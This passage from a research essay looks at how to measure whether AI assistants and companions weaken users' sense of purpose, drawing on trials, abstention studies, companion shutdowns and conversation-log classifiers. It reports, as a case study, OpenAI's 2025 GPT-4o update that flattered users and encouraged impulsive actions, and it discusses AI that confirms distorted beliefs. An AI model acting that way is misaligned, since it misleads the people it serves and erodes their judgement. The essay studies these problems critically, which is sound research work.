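Other trials give everyone an AI and vary how much it does. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT the next. One group only approved or rejected the AI's output, a second planned the story and left the drafting and editing to the AI, and a third worked with it throughout. All three groups took about the same time. Students who only approved or rejected the AI's output were the least satisfied, and their stories lost 0.43 points in quality on a seven-point scale relative to those of students who worked with it throughout.

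This is evidence against divergence in one respect, because satisfaction fell when people lost control, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have detected the loss of control. But Hosanagar and Ahn forbade the first group to contribute any ideas, whereas Ruth chose her arrangement and enjoys the spare days. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A better model might write a story that pleased them while leaving them just as little to do, and their satisfaction might well not fall.

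Wenting He (2026), in *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation*, measured something closer to self-direction. She had 162 novices and experts make music with low, medium or high automation. More automation meant less effort, but also less ownership and a weaker sense of being in charge, especially for experts. This partly fits Weng and colleagues' finding, from imagined scenarios, that well-being was higher when people shared control with the AI than when it took over. Her participants did the task rather than imagining it, but she measured only how they felt about a single session.

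Some experiments found that AI improved people's experience of work or study. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product development, professionals who used AI reported more positive emotions. This result and Wu and colleagues' come from different people doing different tasks, so together they can't show that AI makes the same work more pleasant but less motivating.

*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (2026) reviews studies in which AI tools increased motivation, including language courses of 8 to 12 weeks. These results may differ from those of Wu and colleagues because a language tutor makes the learner practise, while an assistant that drafts emails removes the practice. If that is right, Ruth could benefit from an assistant that asked her to rank the boilers before showing its own ranking.

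### From weeks to years

Apart from those courses, none of these trials assigned people to use an AI for more than six weeks. A null result after four weeks is weak evidence against a slow loss of meaning. Ruth's presence-of-meaning score fell by about 1.8 SD over two years, or 0.075 SD a month if the fall was steady. Even if everyone lost meaning that fast, a one-month trial would need about 1,200 people per group to detect it. If the average loss were 0.10 SD a year, a one-month trial would need about 95,000 people per group, and a one-year trial would need about 800.

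A positive result is also hard to extend beyond the length of the trial. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm chatbot faded within a month, and the drop in motivation after using AI could fade too. Other effects may take longer than a month to begin. Ruth might still judge boilers well for a year without practice, and the caretakers would keep ringing her until they had learnt to rely on the database.

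Short trials are better suited to identifying which kinds of AI use to track. Results so far suggest recording whether users write their own goals, who makes the plan, and whether other people still rely on the users. A panel study could then test whether users who hand these roles over to an AI lose more purpose in later years.

Running a trial for years is difficult, partly because people in the comparison group will use AI anyway. Nearly half of Fang and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT at least a few times a week before the trial began. The same problem affects trials in which existing users must stop using AI.

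Researchers could instead randomly offer a free subscription to half of a large sample and let everyone choose how much to use an assistant. Suppose that after a year 60% of the people with the offer use one regularly, compared with 30% of those without it, and that average purpose is 0.03 SD lower in the group with the offer. If the offer affects purpose only by increasing use, the estimated effect on people who use an assistant regularly because of the offer is −0.03 ÷ 0.30, or −0.10 SD. Because the offer changes the behaviour of only three people in ten, the trial would need about 8,900 people per group. A large AI company could afford a trial of that size, but few universities could.

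A cheaper first step would be to follow up with people who have already taken part in a trial. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 people to five versions of a chatbot, and those groups remain comparable over time, provided similar people reply from each. Asking them a year later to complete a purpose scale and report their current AI use would show whether a month with a warm chatbot had changed their sense of purpose or their AI use.

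## Studies of people who stop using AI

Trials that introduce people to AI get harder to run as more people have already used it. Researchers can instead pay existing users to stop. Dora Zhao, who led such a trial at Stanford University, told the news site PsyPost that her team wanted to study sustained use because AI assistants were already common (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*).

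Stopping AI use would reverse the effects of starting only if those effects faded as quickly as they arrived and the interruption had no effects of its own. Suppose Ruth gave up her assistant for two weeks. She would have to write a report without it, relying on a feel for boilers that she hasn't used in two years, and her competence score might well fall. That could mean the assistant makes her more capable, or that relying on it has made her less capable without it. If her score didn't change, using the assistant might still have harmed her, because two weeks is too short to relearn a skill or repair a neglected friendship.

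In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants were frustrated by how long everything took. Some accepted worse writing, and one admitted to putting tasks off until the study ended, which would have been harder during a longer break. But they also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own. This is the reverse of divergence, with less pleasant days but a stronger sense of ownership. A study of ten people without a comparison group can't show how common the pattern is.

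### Two weeks without an assistant

The Stanford trial ran from May to July 2026. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to avoid all AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. Giving the control group a short break made the purpose of the study harder to guess. About 85% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the results apply more to assistants than to companions.

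A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices, though it could not detect use of another company's app on a phone. Participants earned $80 for completing the two-week break or $5.71 for completing the one-day break. Everyone answered one survey before the break, four more over the following weeks, and 11 short daily surveys. Another survey followed two weeks after the break.

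| Outcome | End of the break | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | −0.16 SD |
| Competence | Not significant | +0.18 SD |
| Autonomy | Not significant | +0.18 SD |
| Emotional state | Not significant | +0.08 SD, not significant |
| Other psychological well-being | Not significant | +0.07 SD, not significant |

During the two weeks, the abstaining group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking an AI.

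The fall in loneliness is small and uncertain. Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect a difference of 0.30 SD, three times what they found. Their p-value of .03 implies a 95% interval of about −0.19 to −0.01. An estimate closer to zero than about −0.09 would not have been significant, so the trial could have detected a true effect of −0.05 only by overestimating it. The later result's interval, roughly −0.30 to −0.02, overlaps heavily with the first, so there is little evidence that the benefit grew.

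The 172 abstainers who shared their records used ChatGPT less in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before the trial. They may have been less lonely because they were still using it less, so the later result does not show that a break has lasting effects after people return to their old habits.

The researchers also departed from their preregistered plan (the one they published in advance), which was to compare scores at the end of the break, adjusting for scores at the start. Their main analysis used every round of answers and adjusted for demographic characteristics. Using more rounds is a sensible way to gain precision, but choosing a model after seeing the data can make a chance result look significant. A check closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. This is reassuring about the size of the effect but doesn't establish that it would have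 been significant under that plan.

Dropout is a greater concern. By the end of the break, 14% of the abstaining group had left the study, compared with 26% of the control group, perhaps because the abstainers had more money at stake. The analysis assumes that participants' earlier answers account for any relevant difference between those who left and those who stayed. If, even after accounting for those answers, the control participants who left were 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed, while the abstainers who left were typical of their group, dropout alone would produce the whole 0.10 SD difference. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the result.

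Imperfect compliance probably made the measured effect smaller. Of those who finished, 81% of the abstaining group and 92% of the control group kept to their assigned break. If the abstainers who broke the rules gained nothing, the effect on those who followed them would be about 0.12 SD (the measured 0.10 SD divided by 0.81).

Participants may also have been unusually willing to live without AI. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the researchers screened, only 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who can't imagine doing their jobs without an assistant would probably have refused, and stopping may affect them most. OpenAI funded the participants' compensation through a grant, but the researchers had already decided to study ChatGPT and report that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

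### Did competence recover while satisfaction stayed level?

Competence and autonomy both rose after a break from AI, while mood and wider well-being changed less. This is roughly what one would expect if AI use had been weakening people's sense of competence and self-direction without making them unhappy. Of the results in these trials, it is the closest to the pattern of an erosion of purpose.

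These results call for caution. Neither score differed significantly between the groups at the end of the break, when the difference in AI use was greatest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effects may take longer than two weeks to develop. Alternatively, the break may have made work harder, which would have held competence scores down until participants had their assistants back. Completing a difficult two-week break and earning $80 for it may also have made participants feel more capable and in control of their choices, and giving up something else, such as sugar, might have had the same effect.

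The autonomy result is also statistically borderline, falling exactly at the conventional 5% threshold after correction for multiple tests. Autonomy rose by about 0.12 SD more than wider well-being, but that difference would be significant only if the two estimates correlated at about .7 or higher. Wider well-being also fails an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 SD (its 90% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.17), so the trial doesn't show that satisfaction stayed level.

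The study by Zhao and colleagues doesn't settle the question of purpose either, because it reports only a single overall result for well-being. Its well-being questions came from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving. If these covered both purpose and life satisfaction, the researchers could compare the two without collecting new data.

The trial measured the loneliness of participants who asked for help, but not whether the people they asked felt more needed. When someone rings her mother for a recipe, her mother gets to be useful. Oh and colleagues' participants often avoided asking because they assumed others would find it a burden. If that assumption is wrong, AI may be depriving people of requests they would have been glad to receive. Taking away Ruth's own assistant would do little to reverse this, because the caretakers would still get their answers from the database.

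### The experiments on Facebook

The model for this design is an experiment on social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). Participants' subjective well-being improved, and they spent more time with family and friends. They also watched more television alone and knew less about the news.

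After the break, people used Facebook much less and put a lower value on having it. Measures of product satisfaction taken beforehand, such as daily use and the price they put on access, would have suggested that Facebook was worth more to them than they later judged. An AI trial could collect the same valuation before and after a break. Ruth's answer might change after a month without her companion.

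Two larger experiments followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. The difference for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, according to the magazine Reason (2025). Both estimates are below 0.10 SD, the limit suggested earlier for a negligible change. They might have been larger if the comparison groups had kept using the platforms throughout, because both groups would have shared any lasting benefit from the first week away.

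The index did not cover purpose, so the Facebook experiments are mainly useful for estimating how large an effect to expect. If six weeks without a product that people use every day changes mood by about 0.05 SD, researchers testing AI abstention should probably plan for effects of about that size rather than 0.30 SD.

### When a companion disappears

Users also lose access to AI through outages, legal bans, company closures and changes of model, which can serve as natural experiments. Some of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed gave up chatbots between the two rounds. They might have quit because they had met someone or because the chatbot was making them miserable, so their later well-being is weak evidence of the effect of stopping. As *Beyond Code* (2025) explains, a sudden loss of access affects everyone at once, which largely removes this problem. It describes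 an analysis of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which found no significant overall change in Italian programmers' output and some improvement among the less experienced ones. Nobody appears to have measured the programmers' sense of competence.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on companions. It compiles 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended people's access to a companion. Eleven were closures or removals, such as the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate. Others were subtler, as when Replika stopped offering erotic role-play but kept its companions running.

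The researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of these events, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before an event and tests whether the level jumps or the slope changes afterwards. They also used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to help account for wider shifts in mood online.

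When an average disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the 95% interval for suicidal thoughts included no change. If 5% of posts expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards. The rise in stress then shrank by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, it would disappear in roughly 15 days, just after the study ended. Disruptions that removed something people relied on to sustain the relationship produced larger jumps, especially in loneliness and suicidal expression.

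These figures describe forums rather than individuals. If distressed users post more after a closure while contented ones move to another app, the share of anxious posts will rise even if nobody has become more anxious. Software classified the posts by their wording, and people whose companion has disappeared may use the language of grief whatever their wider state of mind. Unless access was lost completely, the researchers also generally included an event only if users had visibly objected to it, so the sample probably overstates how upsetting a typical change is.

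Still, some of the grief is clearly real. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes users whose grief is comparable to that of losing a person. This grief alone doesn't establish that the companion was good for them or that it had made them dangerously dependent.

Grief over losing an AI companion shows that the user was attached to it, but people can become attached to a companion whether it supports or weakens their sense of purpose. Suppose two people lose the same companion. One had talked through her plans with it every evening and then carried them out, while the other had talked to it instead of making any plans. They might grieve equally, though the companion had supported the first person's sense of purpose and weakened the second's. People also mourn relationships that were bad for them. Ruth would probably miss her companion more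 than her assistant, even if the assistant had done more to weaken her sense of purpose.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need purpose scores from before the loss and for many months after it. If someone's sense of purpose fell at first and later rose above its old level, the companion had probably been taking the place of something that gave them more purpose. If their sense of purpose stayed low, the companion may have been supporting it, or the shock of the loss may have done lasting damage. A 14-day window covers only the period when grief is strongest.

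### Difference-in-differences

The earlier panel example subtracted light users' change in purpose from heavy users' change, which is a form of difference-in-differences. The same method works when an app closes. Suppose one companion app closes in March while a rival stays open, and a panel has measured purpose among users of both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average purpose | December | February | May |
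|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the app that closed | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Users of the rival app | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Looking only at the first row, one would think that the closure had cost people 0.1 points. But the rival's users lost 0.3 points over the same months, so the estimate is

(4.5 − 4.6) − (4.6 − 4.9) = +0.2 points.

On this evidence, people who lost their companion ended up with more purpose than they would have had otherwise. This conclusion assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the closure, even if they started at different levels, an assumption known as parallel trends. The December scores partly support this, since both groups fell by 0.1 points before the closure. But a later event could still have affected only one group. For example, a change to the rival app in April could have made its users miserable.

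In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to study people starting to use a companion rather than losing one. They identified Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they joined a Replika forum. One comparison group had posted about voice assistants such as Alexa. The other was general Reddit users, to whom the researchers assigned arbitrary start dates. The researchers matched people on earlier activity, language and signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users and more than 12,000 others.

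Relative to both comparison groups, Replika users' posts showed more loneliness and more suicidal thinking afterwards. The difference-in-differences estimates for loneliness were 0.58% and 0.44%, apparently in percentage points of posts. The average loneliness measure rose by only 0.03 among Replika users, while it fell by 0.47 among voice-assistant users and by 0.30 among general users. Yuan and colleagues describe the result as an increase, but these averages suggest that nearly all of the difference comes from the comparison groups' posts showing less loneliness.

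That could still be a harm if Replika users would also have recovered without the app. But the matching alone could have produced the same result. If people who take up Replika usually write about loneliness more than others do, their matches were probably having an unusually lonely year and would return to normal the next. Yuan and colleagues report checking that the groups' earlier trends were parallel, but that check can miss this problem.

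Other explanations are also possible. The date marks when someone first posted about Replika, which might be just after a divorce. Difference-in-differences wouldn't remove the effect of the divorce, because it removes only the differences between people that stay constant. The following year's posts include those in Replika forums, where people explain why they wanted a companion, so they might write about loneliness more without being lonelier. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causation. It doesn't measure purpose, and it would be hard to build a good measure from Reddit posts.

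A planned restriction could provide a cleaner comparison. When Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, users a few months below and above that age were presumably much alike, but only the younger ones lost access. Researchers who had already been surveying both groups about their sense of purpose could have compared them, provided that the users had given their real ages.

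### The trial that is missing

No abstention trial has yet reported separate results for purpose and life satisfaction. A trial that does should last about three months, long enough for the first weeks of frustration to pass and for people to have to do work they might postpone in a shorter trial. Paying participants $40 a week, as Zhao and colleagues did, would cost $480 per person over 12 weeks. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD takes about 800 people per group with a good baseline measure, so paying the abstaining group alone would cost $384,000.

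Partial limits would be cheaper and closer to what people might actually do. One group could have two days a week without AI, enforced by a browser extension. Another could keep its assistants but have to make each decision first, so that Ruth would rank the buildings herself before seeing the assistant's draft. If purpose rose in the second group but not the first, that would suggest that what matters is who makes the decisions rather than how much people use AI. (An AI company could run such a comparison with a holdout group.)

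Everyone would answer the same questions about purpose, need satisfaction and life satisfaction before the trial, after two, six and twelve weeks, and three months later. A short task done without AI each time would help distinguish people who feel less capable because work has become harder from people who have lost a skill and are recovering it. Researchers should treat the two-week scores as measuring disruption and decide in advance to base their main conclusion on the twelve-week scores.

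To test whether AI makes people feel less needed, researchers would have to assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to stop using it. If everyone at Ruth's housing association stopped using AI for three months, the caretakers would have to start ringing her again.

Studies of companions require more care, given how users react on forums when companions vanish. Participants could cut down gradually, from an hour a day to twenty minutes, with plenty of warning and the option of going back. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew an AI interaction was about to end. Researchers would also have to exclude anyone at risk of suicide, so the results might not apply to some of the people who depend on companions most.

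## Interviews and conversation logs

Surveys and trials only reach people who agree to take part, but an AI company has a record of what its users typed, including those who ignore surveys. Researchers could see from Ruth's conversations whether she ranks the boilers herself or leaves that to the assistant, and whether she ever mentions a project of her own. The conversations don't include a purpose score, so researchers have to guess which patterns might indicate a loss of purpose and then check the guess.

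### From conversations to counts

Staff can't read millions of private chats, and most users wouldn't want them to. Companies instead use a classifier, a program that labels each conversation. The classifier is usually a language model following written instructions.

A company that wants to count how often people ask the AI to make decisions for them first has to define what counts, for example "the user asks the AI to choose something that affects her own life or work, and gives no view of her own". The definition needs rules for borderline cases, such as choosing a font, and an option for "nothing notable". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model forced to give an answer about every conversation will always find one. It gives the hypothetical example of a model concluding that a user dislikes running because she asked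 for book recommendations.

The model and human reviewers then label the same sample of conversations independently, and the researchers compare the labels. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes such a check. Three people practised on 11 conversations that users had agreed to share and then labelled 100. Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation and 89.8% on whether the AI had pushed back against the user.

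The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. If pushback was as rare in the test sample, a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with people about 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore report both sensitivity, the share of conversations with the sign that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of conversations without the sign that it does not flag.

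The sample also has to be large and exclude conversations used to adjust the classifier's instructions. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested each of their questions on ten public conversations. The model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the instructions until it got all ten right. The new wording may work for those ten conversations but be no better on others. Even if the model got ten new conversations right, its true accuracy could still be about 70%.

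Finally, the company runs the classifier on all conversations and gives researchers only the totals. This protects users, but nobody can open a flagged conversation to see what went wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch.

### Counting something rare

Even small error rates can badly distort the count of a rare sign. Suppose the sign appears in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. A million conversations would give the following results.

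| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. The company would also think the sign was eleven times as common as it is. If the true rate doubled over a year, the number of flags would rise by only 9%, to 11,880, which the company could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuation.

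The company could subtract the false alarms it expects, but it would need to know the specificity precisely. If it assumed 98.9% instead of 99%, it would expect 10,989 false alarms, more than the total number of flags. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 150,000 conversations that lack the sign.

A second classifier helps more. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the conversations both flagged would contain the sign. In practice, two language models will often misclassify the same conversations, so the improvement would be smaller.

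### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI used classifiers to analyze conversations in the project that also produced the month-long trial with 981 adults. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. That figure seems to count classifications rather than conversations, since *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations.

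Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. They built 25 classifiers. Five checked whole conversations for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. If one of these detected a theme, the others checked for details, such as whether the user expressed affection or the AI used a pet name.

Most of the heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But in the top tenth, emotional signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all conversations would hide these people. Anthropic's finding that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional has this limitation, because its sample contained barely more than one such conversation per user.

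OpenAI also received 4,076 responses to a short survey. Phang and colleagues could compare logs with responses for only about 400 people, apparently all heavy users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often and showed more affection in their chats. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect how people regard ChatGPT. But the survey questions were about ChatGPT, not life in general, so the responses can't show whether the same signs are associated with a weaker sense of purpose.

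In the logs, heavy users triggered some classifiers more than twice as often as the random sample, but the two groups' survey answers differed only slightly. The people who answered the survey may have been unusual, or people may behave quite differently with a chatbot but describe it in much the same way. The second explanation would be a reason to collect both kinds of data.

Phang and colleagues also tracked heavy users over time by fitting a line to each person's daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. For most users the share stayed flat or fell, and for a minority it rose. People entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users, so some of the decline may be a return to normal after an unusual day. The same method could detect Ruth handing over a little more each month.

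### Handing over judgement

Anthropic's study of disempowerment comes closer to measuring self-direction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations that had the potential to disempower. They rated three kinds of potential from none to severe:

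- Reality distortion, as when the AI confirms a user's belief that her colleagues are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion, as when a user relies on the AI to tell her whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion, as when a user has the AI write her messages to a partner and sends them unchanged.

A study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 used one model to discard conversations that seemed irrelevant and a stronger one to rate the rest. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion, and the other two kinds of distortion were rarer at that level. Milder cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

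The objection from the worked example could be raised against a rate of 0.076%. This classifier must be much more specific than the one in the example, since its false-alarm rate would be only 0.076% even if every flag were wrong, but that doesn't tell us what share of the flags were right. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a model rating of "severe" and a human rating of "moderate" as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

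Direct evidence of harm was less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that didn't fit their values, often by sending a message they regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

Ruth would probably not appear in these figures. The first model was meant to discard purely technical work, and it would probably classify a conversation about boilers that way. Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This definition is reasonable, but it means low rates of disempowerment are no evidence against a loss of competence.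 And because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they couldn't see anyone's habits change.

### What users' ratings miss

Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't just because people rate personal advice more generously than code.

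Users' ratings don't establish that they prefer to be disempowered. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves. Someone who asks for a verdict and gets one may simply be pleased that the AI answered.

Ratings were well below average when users had already acted or made a judgement against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret. When users had adopted a distorted belief, which they mostly didn't recognise as one, their ratings were above average. Product satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor way to detect a loss unless users have noticed it.

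Ratings also make it hard to track changes over time. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been handing over more of their judgement, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations would make up more of the ratings even if people relied on AI no more than before.

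OpenAI had already found that users' approval can be misleading. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

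OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

User approval misled OpenAI in testing and probably in training too. However, OpenAI lists feedback from a wider group of users among the signals that helped it recognise the problem over the following weekend. The company didn't measure whether the update affected anyone's self-direction. The flattery was so blatant that people noticed it within days, whereas nothing about a well-written repairs report would alert Ruth to a problem.

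OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would not help in Ruth's case, because she has been satisfied for two years.

### Four signs to test

The content of conversations might reveal a loss of purpose even if ratings can't. The table lists four possible signs, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

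| Sign in the logs | Innocent explanation | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| She hands over work she used to do or wanted to learn | The work was tedious, and she has found a better use for her time | Competence items and a short unaided task |
| She asks the AI to decide | The choice is trivial, or she wants a second opinion | Autonomy items, and whether she still stands behind the decision |
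| She mentions fewer projects of her own | She has finished one, or pursues it without AI | Presence-of-meaning items, and whether she can name something she is working towards |
| She mentions fewer other people | A quarrel has ended, or she has become more discreet | Relatedness items, and who has recently asked for her help |

Shao and colleagues provide the best figures on delegation and learning. In their sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from spring 2026, people led the work in 72% of conversations, and the AI did the work with little or no human involvement in 18%. The AI taught the user something in 67% of the conversations they assessed. This is mildly reassuring, but the AI can explain something without the user learning it.

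The 18% isn't necessarily worrying either. The AI most often worked on its own on tasks such as making slides and converting documents, and few people get their sense of purpose from such work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people decide what to hand over partly by how much they value taking part in the activity. A better warning sign would be that someone has stopped doing a task she used to do herself and cared about. Even that could mislead, because in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, the people who delegated more rated their capability higher.

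Logs also miss what people do after the conversation ends. Shao and colleagues found that people usually reworked the AI's output and used it unchanged in only 13% to 21% of conversations, depending on the stakes, but they note that some of those people may have edited it later. Ruth corrects the figures in her word processor, so in the logs she would look as if she had accepted every draft unchanged.

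Users' requests for an AI to decide for them are easier to interpret when the classifier records what is at stake. Sharma and colleagues rate asking whether to send a message now as mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life as severe. But relying on advice can be sensible, as it is with a doctor. Whether the user weighs the advice matters more, and she may do that after closing the chat.

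None of these studies counted how often users mentioned their own projects. A lack of such mentions would correctly identify Ruth, who has no projects of her own, but it would also wrongly identify a colleague who was planning the insulation work in a paper notebook.

Mentions of other people may be the least reliable of the four. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the conversations with potential for distorted beliefs and judgements were most often about other people, such as a partner's motives or character. A user who asks every evening whether her husband is a narcissist mentions another person each time. Descriptions of doing something with or for other people would be a more specific sign.

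To test any of these signs, researchers would need users' consent to link their logs to their questionnaire answers. They should finalize the classifier using one group of users and then test it on another. They should also check whether the sign predicts purpose among people who are equally satisfied with life. If it doesn't, it is probably a sign of general unhappiness, which a single question could measure more easily.

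Suppose a sign in users' conversations has a true correlation of .30 with their sense of purpose, and the reliabilities are .50 for the sign and .87 for the purpose scale. The observed correlation would be about .20, and a study of 200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI's 400 linked users would have been enough. Testing whether changes in the sign go with changes in purpose takes more people. If both changes have a reliability of .30, a true correlation of .30 would appear as .09, and the study would need nearly 1,000 people to answer twice.

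### Interviews with 80,508 people

Logs show what people do with AI but seldom what they hope or fear will come of it. Interviews can reveal those hopes and fears, but they take a lot of staff time when people conduct them. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude that asked set questions and its own follow-ups. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

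Many people began by saying that they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families. A questionnaire about productivity would have missed this. It would also be worth asking Ruth what she had hoped to do with the days the assistant saves her.

When the interviewer asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their values, people gave answers that included these concerns:

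| Concern | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Losing human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Losing skills or the habit of thinking | 16.3% |
| Losing meaning or the value of creative work | 11.7% |
| Isolation, dependence and other harm to well-being | 11.2% |

These are mostly fears about the future, and some are about society more than the speaker. The first category, for example, includes AI systems making decisions without oversight. Anthropic separately classified whether people spoke from experience. About 8% had seen a decline in thinking or skills first-hand, and about 5% had seen emotional dependence. But "first-hand" includes seeing these effects in others. Educators reported declining skills 2.5 to 3 times as often as average, presumably because they see it in their students.

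The interviews show that people can value AI and worry about it at the same time. Those who valued its emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A lawyer in Israel who saves time by having AI review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The lawyer would probably still rate the product highly. Such remarks are a good basis for survey questions because they describe a possible loss in users' own words.

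We can't learn from these interviews how common the loss of purpose is. With 80,508 interviews, the margin of error for the 11.2% is only about 0.2 percentage points, but it covers only chance variation among people who volunteer. Suppose 5% of all users have become emotionally dependent on AI. They will make up 9.5% of the interviewees if they are twice as likely as other users to accept the invitation, and 2.6% if they are half as likely. Interviewing ten times as many volunteers would not reduce this error.

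Like Anthropic's survey of Claude users, the interviews missed people who had already stopped using Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who had already found Claude valuable, and that asking about hopes first may have made their answers more positive. The AI interviewer may also have made some people politer about AI and led others to admit things they would hide from a person.

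To estimate what share of users say they are losing something, Anthropic could invite a random sample of a few thousand current and former users, pay them, and keep contacting those who don't reply. It could randomly assign half of them to a human interviewer and half to an AI interviewer, which would show how much the AI interviewer affects the answers. If everyone also filled in a purpose scale, researchers could check whether people who say they are losing something score lower on it.

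## What an AI company could monitor

An AI company is well placed to study its own users because it can reach millions of them, knows how they use the product, and can choose at random who gets a new feature. A sensible programme would run simple measurements all the time and add more intensive ones when the results suggest a possible loss of purpose.

### Two questions inside the product

Suppose an assistant has 10 million weekly users. Each week the company picks 0.1% of them at random, or 10,000 people, and asks how satisfied they are with life and how clear a sense of purpose they have. If 5% answer, the company gets 500 answers a week and 6,500 a quarter. With 80% power, the smallest change it can detect between two quarters is

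2.8 × √(2 ÷ 6,500) ≈ 0.05 SD,

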